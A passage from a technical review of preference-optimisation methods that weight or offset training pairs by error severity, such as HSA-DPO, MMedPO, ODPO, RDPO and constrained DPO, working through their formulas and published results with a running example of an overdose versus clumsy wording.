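| S = 1 (plain DPO) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| S = 3 | 1.50 | 2.60 | 0.21 |
| Weight of 3 outside the loss | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.81 |

The most severe response is at first pushed down three times as hard as in plain DPO, but later less hard. If the chosen response's probability stays the same, the log-probability of a rejected response with a score of 3 has to fall by only 3.3 nats to bring the quantity inside the sigmoid to 1, while that of a response with a score of 1 has to fall by 10. A developer who wanted dangerous responses to become much rarer than clumsy ones would want the higher score to require the larger fall.

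Scaling only one of the two implicit rewards also breaks a step in the derivation of DPO, because the β log Z(x) terms no longer cancel. If S multiplies the rejected response's whole reward, a term (1 − S) β log Z(x) remains, which the HSA-DPO loss omits. The terms still cancel with a weight that multiplies the pair's whole loss.

HSA-DPO nevertheless did better than plain DPO on the same pairs. Xiao and colleagues tested both on LLaVA-1.5, using two benchmarks of hallucination in image descriptions, and had GPT-4V rate the severity of the hallucinations from 0 to 3.

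| | LLaVA-1.5 before training | Plain DPO | HSA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench: responses with a hallucination (CHAIR_S, %) | 46.3 | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| AMBER: responses with a hallucination (%) | 36.4 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Severity as rated by GPT-4V | not given | 0.65 | 0.60 |

Most of the improvement came from the pairs themselves. Plain DPO achieved 39.6 of the 41.0 points gained on Object HalBench and 20.9 of the 23.0 gained on AMBER. (The paper's abstract gives reductions of 76.3 and 36.1 per cent from the base model, but the total gains in its results table work out at 89 and 63 per cent.) The quality of the pairs also mattered a great deal. When the rewriting model corrected responses without first being told where the hallucinations were, CHAIR_S fell only to 42.1.

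The remaining gain is real on these benchmarks but hard to attribute to severity. If the method mainly removed the worst hallucinations, we would expect rated severity to fall faster than the number of hallucinating responses, but it fell by 8 per cent while the two hallucination rates fell by 14 and 21 per cent. The results also have no error bars. On a second model, Qwen-VL-Chat, the AMBER rate barely changed (19.7 to 19.0), though CHAIR_S fell from 14.3 to 11.0.

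The ablation compares real severity scores with a score of 1 for every pair. This changes not only whether the penalty on rejected responses varies with severity, but also its average strength, which might itself reduce hallucinations. Setting every score to the mean of the real scores, or shuffling the real scores among the pairs, would separate the two explanations.

### Clinical relevance as a weight

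*MMedPO* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to medicine and puts the weight outside the loss. It trains LLaVA-Med-1.5, a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about medical images and writes radiology reports, on two kinds of pair. In the first, the rejected response contains a plausible medical falsehood, either sampled from the model or written by GPT-4o. In the second, both responses have the same text, but the rejected one comes with an image in which noise covers the diseased area, so the model learns to rely on what that area shows.

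For the false answers, several language models specialised in medicine take turns giving a relevance score between 0 and 1. Each receives the previous score and either keeps it or proposes another. If there is no consensus after five rounds, the final score is the average of all the scores. For the noisy images, the score is the confidence of a separate tool, MedKLIP, that it has found the diseased area.

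Zhu and colleagues then standardise the scores and clip them to between 0.75 and 1.25. Standardising subtracts the mean and divides by the spread, so every below-average score becomes negative. Without clipping, these negative weights would reverse the gradient and train the model to prefer the false answer. The appendix sets the mean to 1 and the variance to 0.1, but using those numbers in the formula would turn every score between 0 and 1 into zero or less, and clipping would then raise them all to 0.75. The numbers make more sense as the intended mean and variance of the final weights.

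The range of weights is narrow, with the most relevant pair counting at most 1.67 times as much as the least relevant. If half of 1,000 pairs had a weight of 0.75 and half had 1.25, the effective sample size would still be 941. MMedPO therefore avoids almost all the noise that large weights cause, but it hardly departs from plain DPO.

The researchers tested the weights on two sets of questions about medical images, SLAKE and VQA-RAD, and two sets of chest X-ray reports, IU-Xray and MIMIC-CXR. For the questions, each score below is the average of accuracy and recall. For the X-ray reports, it is the average of measures of word overlap with a reference report.

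| | SLAKE | VQA-RAD | IU-Xray | MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answers, unweighted | 55.65 | 47.23 | 10.95 | 6.55 |
| False answers, weighted | 57.62 | 48.67 | 15.66 | 6.58 |
| Noisy images, unweighted | 60.59 | 45.94 | 19.30 | 7.17 |
| Noisy images, weighted | 60.88 | 46.97 | 25.00 | 7.24 |

Weighting helped in all eight comparisons, but the size of the gain varied widely. It added around five points on IU-Xray and less than a tenth of a point on MIMIC-CXR, although both consist of chest X-ray reports. A rise from 10.95 to 15.66 is surprisingly large for weights between 0.75 and 1.25, and repeating the experiment with different random seeds would show how much of it is luck.

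The scores also measure clinical relevance rather than harm. The medical models are prompted to judge an answer's clinical value, its relevance and specificity, and whether it addresses the question directly. Zhu and colleagues want to reduce the influence of absurd errors, such as a gallstone in the lung, because a model can reject them so easily that it learns little from them. A specific, plausible description of a harmless cyst could score as high as an equally specific and plausible answer that misses a tumour. The tests measure accuracy and word overlap, so they would not show whether the more dangerous mistakes had become rarer.

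### Weighting part of a response

A response giving the correct dose and one giving an overdose may differ by a single character. Weighting the whole pair cannot focus training on that character, so several methods give different weights to different parts of a response.

Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, divide each response into its reasoning and its final answer. They noticed that in about 15 per cent of their model's safety failures, the two parts disagreed: sound reasoning led to an unsafe answer, or bad reasoning led to a safe one. Their method has a judge model score the harmfulness of the reasoning, of the answer and of the whole. They keep a pair only if the harmfulness of the two whole responses differs by more than a threshold. They then calculate a DPO loss for each part and combine them:

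loss = w_reasoning × loss_reasoning + w_answer × loss_answer

The reasoning and the answer are weighted separately. Each part's weight is the difference in harmfulness between the two responses on that part, divided by the sum of the differences for both parts. If the reasoning differs by 1 point and the answer by 4, the weights are 0.2 and 0.8, so most of the correction goes to the answer.

The two weights always add up to 1, so a far more harmful pair has no more total weight than a mild one. A pair whose parts differ by only 0.1 and 0.4 points gets the same 0.2 and 0.8. Harmfulness determines where in the response the correction falls, and the threshold determines whether the pair is used, but neither makes an overdose count for more than a clumsy sentence once both are in the dataset. The formula can also give a negative weight. If the rejected response has the safer reasoning by 1 point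 and the more harmful answer by 3, the weights are −0.5 and 1.5. The negative weight sensibly trains the model towards the safer reasoning, but that part of the loss can then fall without limit.

Hu and colleagues compared their method with plain DPO on four models, using 20 jailbreak techniques (ways of wording a harmful request to get past a model's safeguards). The average success rate of the attacks fell on all four.

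| | Plain DPO | Alignment-Weighted DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9.11% | 3.41% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.04% | 0.58% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.00% | 0.81% |
| Mistral-7B | 3.78% | 0.91% |

The two large improvements came mostly from requests in other languages, where the success rate fell from 26.4 to 4.1 per cent on Llama-2 and from 13.4 to 1.7 per cent on Mistral. On undisguised harmful requests, Llama-2 became slightly worse, with the rate rising from 6.6 to 8.4 per cent. A response counts as a failure if it contains any harmful content, so the success rate doesn't show whether a model gives fewer catastrophic answers or fewer mildly bad ones.

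Other methods set a weight for every token. *Token-Importance Guided Direct Preference Optimization* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses medical advice as its motivating example, where choosing between "safe" and "risk" could reverse the meaning. It estimates a token's importance from how strongly the model's output probabilities respond to small changes in that token, then rescales the result to between 0 and 1. A token can be influential in this sense without being dangerous. *TD-DPO* (2026), written for conversations about autism therapy, builds pairs that differ in only a few key tokens and weights those tokens differently from the shared ones. That would suit the overdose pair well, since it would concentrate training on the dose.

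*GAW-PO* (2026) also weights the tokens of the rejected response between 0 and 1, where a weight of 1 gives the same penalty as plain DPO. It can reduce the penalty on the harmless words around "50 mg", but it cannot penalise the dose more heavily than plain DPO does. For a heavier penalty, a developer would have to combine token weights with a severity weight on the pair.

### Severity and difficulty

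Much of the research on weighted DPO uses weights unrelated to harm. Some papers weight pairs by the reliability of their labels, as in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026). Others weight them by difficulty, giving more influence to pairs whose two responses are hard to tell apart. Difficulty weights can work against severity weights, because dangerous errors are often obvious.

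Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, first trains a separate reward model and uses it to estimate the reward gap h between the two responses in each pair. The weight is

w = σ(c·h) / σ(h)

where the coefficient c is above 1 for gaps smaller than a chosen threshold and below 1 for larger gaps. If the reward model strongly favours the rejected response, which suggests a wrong label, the formula could produce an enormous weight, so Rho sets w to 1 in that case.

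Suppose the reward model has learned the gaps implied by the labellers' votes, 4.6 for the overdose and 0.41 for the clumsy sentence. Suppose also that c is 0.5 for the overdose and 4 for the clumsy sentence. The overdose pair then has a weight of 0.92 and the clumsy pair a weight of 1.39. The clumsy pair's target margin rises from 0.41 to 1.6, while the overdose pair's falls from 4.6 to 4.5. The overdose pair's target was 11 times as large as the clumsy pair's and is now less than 3 times as large.

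Ming, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Improving Medical Calculation of LLMs with Embedded Coding*, measure difficulty with the model's own probabilities. Their weight is

w = 1 − | π(chosen) − π(rejected) | / ( π(chosen) + π(rejected) )

which is 1 if the two responses are equally probable and approaches 0 as they move apart. They recalculate it after every pass through the data. If the model currently considers the correct dose 99 times as probable as the overdose, the overdose pair has a weight of 0.02. If it considers the good wording 1.5 times as probable as the clumsy one, that pair has a weight of 0.80.

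| Weighting | Overdose pair | Clumsy pair |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 1 | 1 |
| Severity, as stipulated | 100 | 1 |
| Rho | 0.92 | 1.39 |
| Ming and colleagues | 0.02 | 0.80 |

Difficulty weights are meant to focus training on what the model still has to learn, but a pair that is easy to rank can still cause most of the harm. If the only possible answers were the two in each pair, a model with odds of 99 to 1 would give the overdose once in 100 answers, for an expected harm of 0.01 × 100 = 1 per answer. Odds of 1.5 to 1 would produce the clumsy sentence 40 times in 100, for a lower expected harm of 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. A developer could multiply the difficulty and severity weights, which here would give 2 for the overdose and 0.8 for the clumsy sentence.

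Because the second formula takes an absolute value, a pair would also get a weight of 0.02 if the model gave the overdose 99 times the probability of the correct dose, even though this is the case that most needs correcting. Ming and colleagues partly compensate by adding ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the chosen response, with a weight of 1 − w. This makes the correct dose more probable but does not directly penalise the overdose.

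Difficulty weighting has had some impressive results in improving average quality. Rho trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 97,712 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts and had Gemini 3 Flash compare the results on 1,000 other posts. The margin-adaptive version's win rate exceeded its loss rate against plain DPO by 31 to 35 percentage points, depending on the sampling temperature. Nearly all of the benefit came from amplifying the hard pairs. Rho notes that the experiment covered only one family of models and one task, and errors in summaries of Reddit posts are seldom dangerous.

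Ming and colleagues studied a task much closer to the overdose example. Their models read a patient's notes and write a short program to calculate a result, such as a dose or a measure of kidney function. About 1,500 preference pairs each contained a correct program and a faulty one that the model had written. On LLaMA3-8B, supervised fine-tuning alone reached an accuracy of 54.4 per cent. Plain DPO then reduced accuracy to 41.4 per cent, and the weighted loss reduced it to 47.7. Only the weighted loss with its adaptive fine-tuning term improved on supervised fine-tuning, reaching 55.3 per cent. Accuracy on dosage questions rose from 42.5 to 65.0 per cent on LLaMA3-8B but stayed at 45.0 on Mistral-7B.

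The mix of errors also changed after weighted training, with minor errors falling from 360 to 312 and substantial ones rising from 87 to 144. Ming and colleagues call an error minor if the program has one or two wrong values, coefficients or constants, and substantial if a step is missing or unnecessary or the program fails to run. The shift fits a method that concentrates on pairs with subtle differences and neglects those with blatant ones, though the comparison can't rule out other causes. It doesn't show that the errors became more harmful, because the categories describe faults in the program rather than harm to the patient. A wrong constant that moves a decimal point counts as minor even if it produces a tenfold overdose, while a crash counts as substantial although the nurse gets no dose from it.

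## The case for demanding a larger margin for severe errors

A pair weight makes a model learn faster from a severe error, but the extra push fades as the margin grows, and the weight specifies no distance between the severe error and the correct answer. Some researchers think that this distance is what matters. On their view, a finished medical assistant should rank an overdose further below the correct dose than it ranks clumsy wording below good wording. They subtract an offset Δ from the margin inside the loss:

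−log σ(m − Δ)

With an offset of 0, this is plain DPO, and a pair reaches a loss of 0.313 at a margin of 1. With an offset of 3, the overdose pair reaches that loss only at a margin of 4. At β = 0.1, the log-probabilities of the two doses then have to move apart by 40 nats, compared with 10 for the two wordings. HSA-DPO's severity score instead reduces the change required for more severe errors.

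### Softmax-margin training

The idea is older than DPO. Gimpel and Smith (2010), in *Softmax-Margin CRFs*, trained models to mark the names of people, places and organisations in news articles. Such a model gives each possible labelling y of a sentence a score s(y). Standard training makes the correct labelling more probable but ignores how wrong each alternative is. Softmax-margin training adds the cost of each alternative to its score, so that the loss for a sentence with correct labelling y* is

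−s(y*) + log Σ_y exp( s(y) + cost(y) )

The correct labelling has a cost of 0. Because the cost inflates the score of a bad alternative during training, the model's own score for it has to fall further to compensate. If there are only two outputs, one chosen and one rejected, the loss simplifies to

log( 1 + exp( −(s_chosen − s_rejected − cost) ) ) = −log σ( s_chosen − s_rejected − cost )

With implicit rewards in place of the scores, this is the DPO loss with an offset equal to the cost.

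Gimpel and Smith prove that the softmax-margin loss is an upper bound on the expected cost of the model's output, so reducing the loss lowers a bound on expected harm. The softmax-margin loss is the sum of the ordinary loss, which cannot be negative, and the logarithm of the average of exp(cost), which is at least the average cost. In DPO the bound covers only the two responses in a pair, and for large costs it is far too high to be informative. If an overdose has a cost of 100 and a probability of 1 in 100, its expected cost is 1, but the logarithm is about 95. The severity of 100 in the running example would also be a poor offset, since at β = 0.1 it would require a relative change of 1,000 nats.

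On the test articles, softmax-margin training raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 85.46 to 85.84, a small but statistically significant gain. The penalty was the number of wrongly labelled words multiplied by a constant, so the experiment tested the value of counting errors more finely. It did not involve errors that were more harmful than others.

### Graded preferences in reward models

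Meta introduced offsets to RLHF in the reward models for its Llama 2 chat models. Labellers recorded whether the chosen response was significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better (*Llama 2*, 2023). The developers turned these grades into offsets, which they called margins, and tried two sizes of offset on the helpfulness reward model. The table gives that model's accuracy, in per cent, at picking the response that labellers preferred.

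| Offsets, from strongest to weakest preference | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 66.9 | 59.8 | 54.5 | 62.5 |
| 1, 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 80.4 | 67.3 | 60.4 | 55.0 | 63.0 |
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |

Accuracy rose most on the pairs with the strongest preferences, but only by 1.6 points. The larger offsets slightly reduced accuracy on near-ties. They also pushed the reward scores towards two extremes, which the developers thought might cause problems for the reinforcement learning that followed.

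Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, compared an offset directly with a weight. They had 6,766 training pairs in which people had marked the chosen response as slightly better, better or much better. They turned these grades into the numbers 1, 2 and 3, and used them either as offsets or as pair weights. They call the weighted version the scaled Bradley-Terry loss. They trained 70-billion-parameter reward models with these two losses and the standard loss, which has neither an offset nor a weight, and tested them on RewardBench, a set of pairs with known preferences. Then they used the same three losses for DPO.

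| | Reward model: RewardBench overall | Reward model: RewardBench safety | DPO: MT-Bench | DPO: AlpacaEval 2 | DPO: Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | 91.5 | 90.5 | 8.66 | 40.4 | 52.8 |
| Offset | 91.5 | 94.6 | 8.58 | 41.1 | 52.6 |
| Weight | 92.7 | 93.2 | 8.74 | 41.0 | 52.9 |

The weight gave the best reward model overall, although the offset did better on the safety questions, which test whether a model prefers refusing an unsafe request to complying with it. Wang and colleagues describe the weighted version as the best in DPO, but the three losses were practically tied, given standard errors of about 1.7 points on AlpacaEval and margins of error of nearly 3 on Arena-Hard. The dataset contained no unsafe content, so a "much worse" response was much less helpful rather than dangerous.

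The offset may not have had a fair test in DPO. The best run with an offset used a β of 0.001. If the offsets were still 1, 2 and 3, the strongest preferences would have needed a relative change of 3,000 nats just to make up for the offset, far more than any short training run produces. The gradient factors would therefore have stayed close to their starting values of 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95, and the offsets would have acted as mild, fixed weights.

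*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which describes the successor dataset, kept the weighted loss because of the reward-model result. Later evidence is less clear. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained reward models from three base models on each of two datasets. The weight beat the offset in five of six comparisons on RewardBench, but the offset won four of six on another benchmark, RM-Bench. On the safety questions in the two benchmarks, each method won six of twelve comparisons.

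One of their tests does favour the offset, which is meant to make stronger preferences produce larger gaps between rewards. They fitted the boundaries between grades separately for each model, then checked how well the gap between two rewards predicted the strength of the human preference. The prediction was within one grade for 48.7 per cent of test pairs with the offset and 37.1 per cent with the weight.

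Afsharrad and colleagues nevertheless regard both methods as ad hoc, because nothing in the data justifies counting "much better" as 3 and "slightly better" as 1. Their alternative learns the boundaries between grades along with the rewards, and its predictions were within one grade for 72.5 per cent of pairs. Compared with the plain loss, it reduced misranked RewardBench pairs from 433 to 282 and the average reward gap on those pairs from 3.83 to 0.50. The smaller gap is harder to interpret, because a model that shrank all its rewards would also have smaller gaps. They have not yet tested the method in DPO.

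Papers use the term "margin" in different senses, so comparisons between them need care. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses a "Bradley-Terry loss with margin", but its margins of 10, 3 and 1 multiply the loss, which makes them weights in the terms used here.

### DPO with an offset

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, gave the method its usual name, ODPO. They justify the loss by imagining that a judge perceives the reward of each response with some random noise. The noise follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. The difference between two such noisy rewards follows a logistic distribution centred on m, which gives

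P(chosen response seems better) = σ(m)

P(chosen response seems better by more than Δ) = σ(m − Δ)

Plain DPO maximises the probability that the chosen response seems better than the rejected one, as given by the Bradley-Terry model. ODPO maximises the probability that it seems better by more than an offset. At a reward margin of 1, the chosen response seems better 73 times in 100 but seems better by more than 3 only 12 times in 100, so a pair with an offset of 3 still has a large loss.

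This makes the offset a target rather than an estimate of how judges behave. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) derives the same formula from an older model in which a judge declares a tie unless the perceived difference exceeds a threshold. In that model, a larger offset for doses would mean that judges find it harder to tell a correct dose from an overdose, the opposite of what one would expect. The case for a severity offset therefore has to rest on what developers want from the language model.

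In their main experiments, Amini and colleagues set the offset to the logarithm of the difference between the two responses' scores. They compared ODPO with plain DPO on three tasks.

The first test was Rafailov and colleagues' sentiment task, run with 5,000, 7,500 or 10,000 pairs and 14 values of β for each method. The Pareto front is the set of results that no other result beats on both sentiment and divergence from the reference model. ODPO produced 100, 66 and 100 per cent of the points on the front for the three dataset sizes.

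The toxicity task is closer to the problem of severe errors. The researchers trained GPT-Neo, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, to give less offensive continuations of 10,000 prompts likely to provoke toxic text. With 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, ODPO cut average toxicity almost by half while plain DPO barely changed it, and every point on the Pareto front came from ODPO. With 10,000 pairs, DPO nearly caught up and ODPO's share of the front fell to 57 per cent. This sudden improvement in DPO between 9,000 and 10,000 pairs is odd, and repeated training runs would show whether the amount of data or chance caused it. An average toxicity score also doesn't show whether the worst outputs became rarer or mildly rude ones became milder.

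In the summarisation task, people rated summaries of Reddit posts on a seven-point scale, and the researchers used the ratings to set the offsets for GPT-J. GPT-4 then compared the two methods' summaries of 100 posts. ODPO won 51 per cent of the comparisons at a sampling temperature of 0, 50 per cent at 0.25, 62 per cent at 0.5, 48 per cent at 0.75 and 57 per cent at 1. With 100 posts the standard error is about 5 points, so only the 62 per cent result clearly differs from an even split.

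### What the logarithm does

With a score difference of d and an offset of log d, the gradient factor at the start of training is

σ(log d) = d / (1 + d)

| Score difference d | Offset | Gradient factor at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2.30 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 1.79 | 0.86 |

When scores lie between 0 and 1, as a toxicity classifier's probabilities do, d is at most 1 and the offset is never positive. The most severe pair possible then needs the same margin as in plain DPO, and every other pair needs a smaller one. The offset therefore relaxes the demand on near-ties rather than raising it for severe pairs. Gimpel and Smith's bound also stops making sense here, because a negative offset would give the rejected response a negative cost.

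In the sentiment task, the researchers scored reviews from 0 to 2 so that a positive and a negative review always differed by at least 1. These pairs had offsets between 0 and 0.69, while pairs of two positive or two negative reviews had offsets of −0.69 or lower. Summarisation, which had the weakest results of the three tasks, was the only one with no negative offsets, since ratings on its seven-point scale differed by 1 to 6 points.

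Demanding a smaller margin for near-ties may well be useful in itself. Amini and colleagues paired any two responses whose scores differed, however slightly. Chen and colleagues found that adding near-ties to plain DPO's training data worsened translation and summarisation at almost every level of divergence. They also note that the developers of Llama 3 discarded pairs with similar responses before DPO. ODPO's success with toxicity might therefore come from ignoring uninformative pairs. If so, a developer could get much of the benefit by filtering the data.

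In a further experiment on film reviews, with 5,000 pairs, Amini and colleagues used the raw score difference as the offset. This difference is always positive, so it does demand a larger margin. It also did better than plain DPO, but it needed a KL divergence of around 1 to reach a reward of about 0.8, which the logarithmic offset reached at a divergence of 0.4.

### Offset and weight at the first training step

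The margin is 0 when training starts, so a pair with offset Δ has a gradient factor of σ(Δ), compared with 0.5 in plain DPO. Because σ(Δ) is always below 1, an offset of any size can at most double a pair's initial gradient, whereas a weight of 100 multiplies it by 100.

The table shows the push on a pair (its gradient factor times any weight) during training. The offset of 4.6 is the natural logarithm of 100.

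| | Push at m = 0 | Push at m = 3 | Margin at which the push falls to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.50 | 0.05 | 2.9 |
| Weight of 3 | 1.50 | 0.14 | 4.1 |
| Offset of 3 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 5.9 |
| Weight of 100 | 50 | 4.7 | 7.6 |
| Offset of 4.6 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 7.5 |

Once the margin m is well above the offset Δ, the push is close to exp(Δ) × exp(−m), which is what a weight of exp(Δ) would give. An offset of 4.6 therefore eventually behaves like a weight of 100, but without the very large initial push. With a 99-to-1 vote against the overdose, the opposing pushes balance at a margin of about 9.2 under either method.

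Because an offset starts gently, it avoids most of the noise that large weights cause. With 10 severe pairs among 1,000, an offset of 4.6 leaves the effective sample size at 991 at the first step, against 39 for a weight of 100. But the severe pairs then have only 2 per cent of the total influence, compared with about half under the weight. If every pair reached a margin of 3, their share would rise to 15 per cent. An offset would therefore do little at first for a developer whose few dose pairs conflict with hundreds of pairs about style.

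### Ratings as part of the reward

ODPO adds the offset to a finished loss. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, derive one from the RLHF objective. They assume that each response has a rating r̂ as well as the hidden reward r behind the judges' choices. Their first method, Ratings DPO (RDPO), maximises

average of [ r + (β/β₁) r̂ ] − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

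The same steps as for plain DPO give the optimal policy

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp( r(x, y)/β + r̂(x, y)/β₁ ) / Z(x)

and solving for the hidden reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x) − (β/β₁) r̂(x, y)

In the Bradley-Terry formula the Z(x) terms cancel again. Writing g for the rating gap between the chosen and rejected responses, the loss on a pair is

−log σ( m − (β/β₁) g )

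This is ODPO with an offset proportional to the rating gap. The new parameter β₁ represents distrust of the ratings, so a smaller value gives them more influence. If β and β₁ are both 0.1, a rating gap of 3 becomes an offset of 3. If β₁ is 0.025 instead, the same gap becomes an offset of 12.

The derivation also shows that RDPO may count the same information twice. Suppose the ratings agree exactly with the hidden rewards. With β and β₁ both at 0.1, the exponent in the optimal policy is then r/0.1 + r/0.1, or r/0.05, the same as for plain DPO with a β of 0.05. Some of RDPO's advantage over DPO might therefore come from allowing larger changes to the model. The main comparison by Viano and colleagues does not rule this out, because it kept DPO's β at 0.1.

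Their second method, ML-RDPO, treats the rating gap as a measurement of the hidden reward gap. It assumes that the measurement error follows a normal distribution with variance V and is independent of the judge's choice. Maximising the joint probability of the observed choices and rating gaps (the ML stands for maximum likelihood) is then the same as minimising

−log σ(m) + (g − m)² / (2V)

The first term is plain DPO. The second pushes the margin up when it is below the rating gap and down when it is above, whereas an offset in ODPO or RDPO never pushes down a margin that has grown too large. A smaller V means more trust in the ratings.

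Suppose the rating gap is 5 for the overdose pair and 1 for the clumsy pair, and V is 1/100, the value Viano and colleagues chose. The margins then settle very close to 5 and 1. At the start of training, the rating term contributes 500 to the push on the overdose pair and 100 to the push on the clumsy pair, while the ranking term contributes 0.5 to each. At this setting, ML-RDPO is almost entirely a regression on the ratings. It comes closest to what advocates of larger margins want, since the more serious error gets both a stronger initial push and a larger final margin. The outcome also depends heavily on how accurate the ratings are.

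ML-RDPO has a practical advantage when only some pairs have ratings, because a developer can leave out the rating term for the others. On Mistral-7B, it still did better than DPO when half of the pairs had no rating.

### Results on three models

Viano and colleagues tested RDPO and ML-RDPO on Zephyr-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, using UltraFeedback's ratings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared the models' answers with GPT-4's on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. RDPO had the highest win rate in three of the six combinations of model and benchmark and came second or third in the rest. ML-RDPO was less consistent but came first on AlpacaEval with Mistral and Zephyr. Averaged over the three models, RDPO came first and ML-RDPO second, ahead of DPO and five other published methods. RDPO's results also varied least between models, but this doesn't show how much they would vary between repeated runs on the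 same model.

The results depended strongly on the confidence parameters. Viano and colleagues tried five values of each on Zephyr-7B and used the best ones for the other two models. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval in per cent, with standard errors of at most 1.5 points. Before preference training, the model scored 15.1. (The paper labels these as win rates against the starting model, but that model would score about 50 against itself, so the opponent was presumably GPT-4.)

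| β₁ | RDPO | V | ML-RDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.7 | 1 | 2.4 |
| 1/10 | 23.4 | 1/10 | 17.7 |
| 1/40 | 17.8 | 1/50 | 19.1 |
| 1/100 | 16.0 | 1/100 | 23.5 |
| 1/125 | 15.2 | 1/200 | 19.6 |

RDPO approaches plain DPO as β₁ grows, and at β₁ = 1, in the first row, it scored lower than the model had before training. Plain DPO may therefore also have performed badly at these settings, which would make any improvement over it look larger. The best β₁ also varies between models. On the much smaller SmolLM2-1.7B it was 1/200, which makes the offset 20 times the rating gap if β is again 0.1.

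Both benchmarks measure how often a judge prefers a model's answer, and neither counts severe errors. UltraFeedback's ratings measure general quality, so the results show that the size of a quality gap can be useful in training, but not whether a severity gap would make dangerous answers rarer. Viano and colleagues also prove that accurate rating gaps can reduce the number of pairs needed, but that theorem is also about average reward.

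Viano and colleagues also tested the effect of wrong ratings by swapping those of the chosen and rejected responses in 10 or 30 per cent of the pairs, which makes the offset negative where it should be positive. On Llama-3.1-8B, RDPO's win rate fell quickly with a β₁ of 1/40 but hardly changed with a β₁ of 1/10. A developer with unreliable severity scores would therefore need to keep the offsets small, which also limits how much larger the margin for an overdose can be than the margin for a clumsy sentence.

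## The case for limiting cost and tail risk

Pair weights and offsets make severe errors count for more, but they still add harm and helpfulness together, so enough small gains in helpfulness can outweigh an overdose. Some researchers reject this trade-off and want developers to decide first how much harm they will accept, then make the model as helpful as possible within that limit. Helpfulness and safety conflict in practice. As Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) point out in *BSO*, the most helpful response to a dangerous prompt is often the most unsafe one, so labellers who judge only helpfulness can reward harm.

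### A limit on expected cost

Suppose every response has a cost c(x, y) as well as a reward r(x, y). The developer keeps the RLHF objective and adds a limit d on the policy's average cost:

maximise average r − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model), subject to average c ≤ d

The standard way to solve such a problem is to replace the limit with a price. The Lagrangian charges λ units of reward for each unit of cost above the limit:

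average r − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model) − λ (average c − d)

For a fixed λ, this is the RLHF objective with r − λc in place of r, plus a constant. The derivation behind DPO therefore gives the optimal policy

π_λ(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp( (r(x, y) − λ c(x, y)) / β ) / Z_λ(x)

With β = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, before rescaling, the cost term multiplies the probability of a clumsy sentence (cost 1) by exp(−0.1), or 0.90. It multiplies the probability of an overdose (cost 100) by exp(−10), or about 1 in 22,000.

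If the labellers' rankings reflect helpfulness alone, solving this formula for r and putting the result into the Bradley-Terry model gives the loss

−log σ( m − λ (c_rejected − c_chosen) )

This is DPO with an offset equal to λ times the difference in cost. For a given λ, limiting harm and demanding a larger margin for severe errors are the same method. With an offset, the developer picks λ directly, whereas with a limit, the developer picks d and searches for the smallest λ that keeps the average cost within d.

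A limit on average cost doesn't completely stop the policy from trading harm for helpfulness. If the policy would stay below the limit anyway, λ is 0 and further harm adds no penalty until the limit is reached. Once the limit binds, λ is the amount of extra helpfulness needed to offset one more unit of harm.

### Safe RLHF and the cost model

Safe RLHF, published in 2023, was an early attempt to apply this to language models. According to Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, it trains a cost model alongside the reward model. Labellers say which of two responses is more harmful and also mark each one as safe or unsafe. The cost model's loss on a pair is

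−log σ(c_worse − c_better) − log σ(s_worse c_worse) − log σ(s_better c_better)

where s is 1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. The first term is the usual reward-model loss, applied to rankings of harm. The other two push the cost of unsafe responses above zero and the cost of safe ones below it, which makes zero a natural limit. PPO then trains the policy on reward minus λ times cost, while λ rises or falls with the policy's measured cost.

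Agreement between labellers sets the scale of this cost. If 99 labellers in 100 mark an overdose as unsafe, the two safety terms alone are minimised at a cost of log(99), about 4.6. An insult that 99 in 100 mark as unsafe gets the same cost. The ranking term could separate them, but labellers compare answers to the same prompt, and few prompts produce both an insult and an overdose.

### Constrained DPO

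Liu, Zheng and Sun's Constrained DPO (C-DPO) keeps the reward and cost models but replaces PPO with repeated runs of DPO:

1. Choose a value of λ and score every response in the dataset by r − λc.
2. Relabel each pair by drawing the winner at random, with the Bradley-Terry probability that these scores imply.
3. Run ordinary DPO on the relabelled pairs.
4. Sample responses from the new policy and measure their average cost.
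5. Raise λ if the average is above the limit, lower it (but not below zero) if the average is under the limit, and start again.

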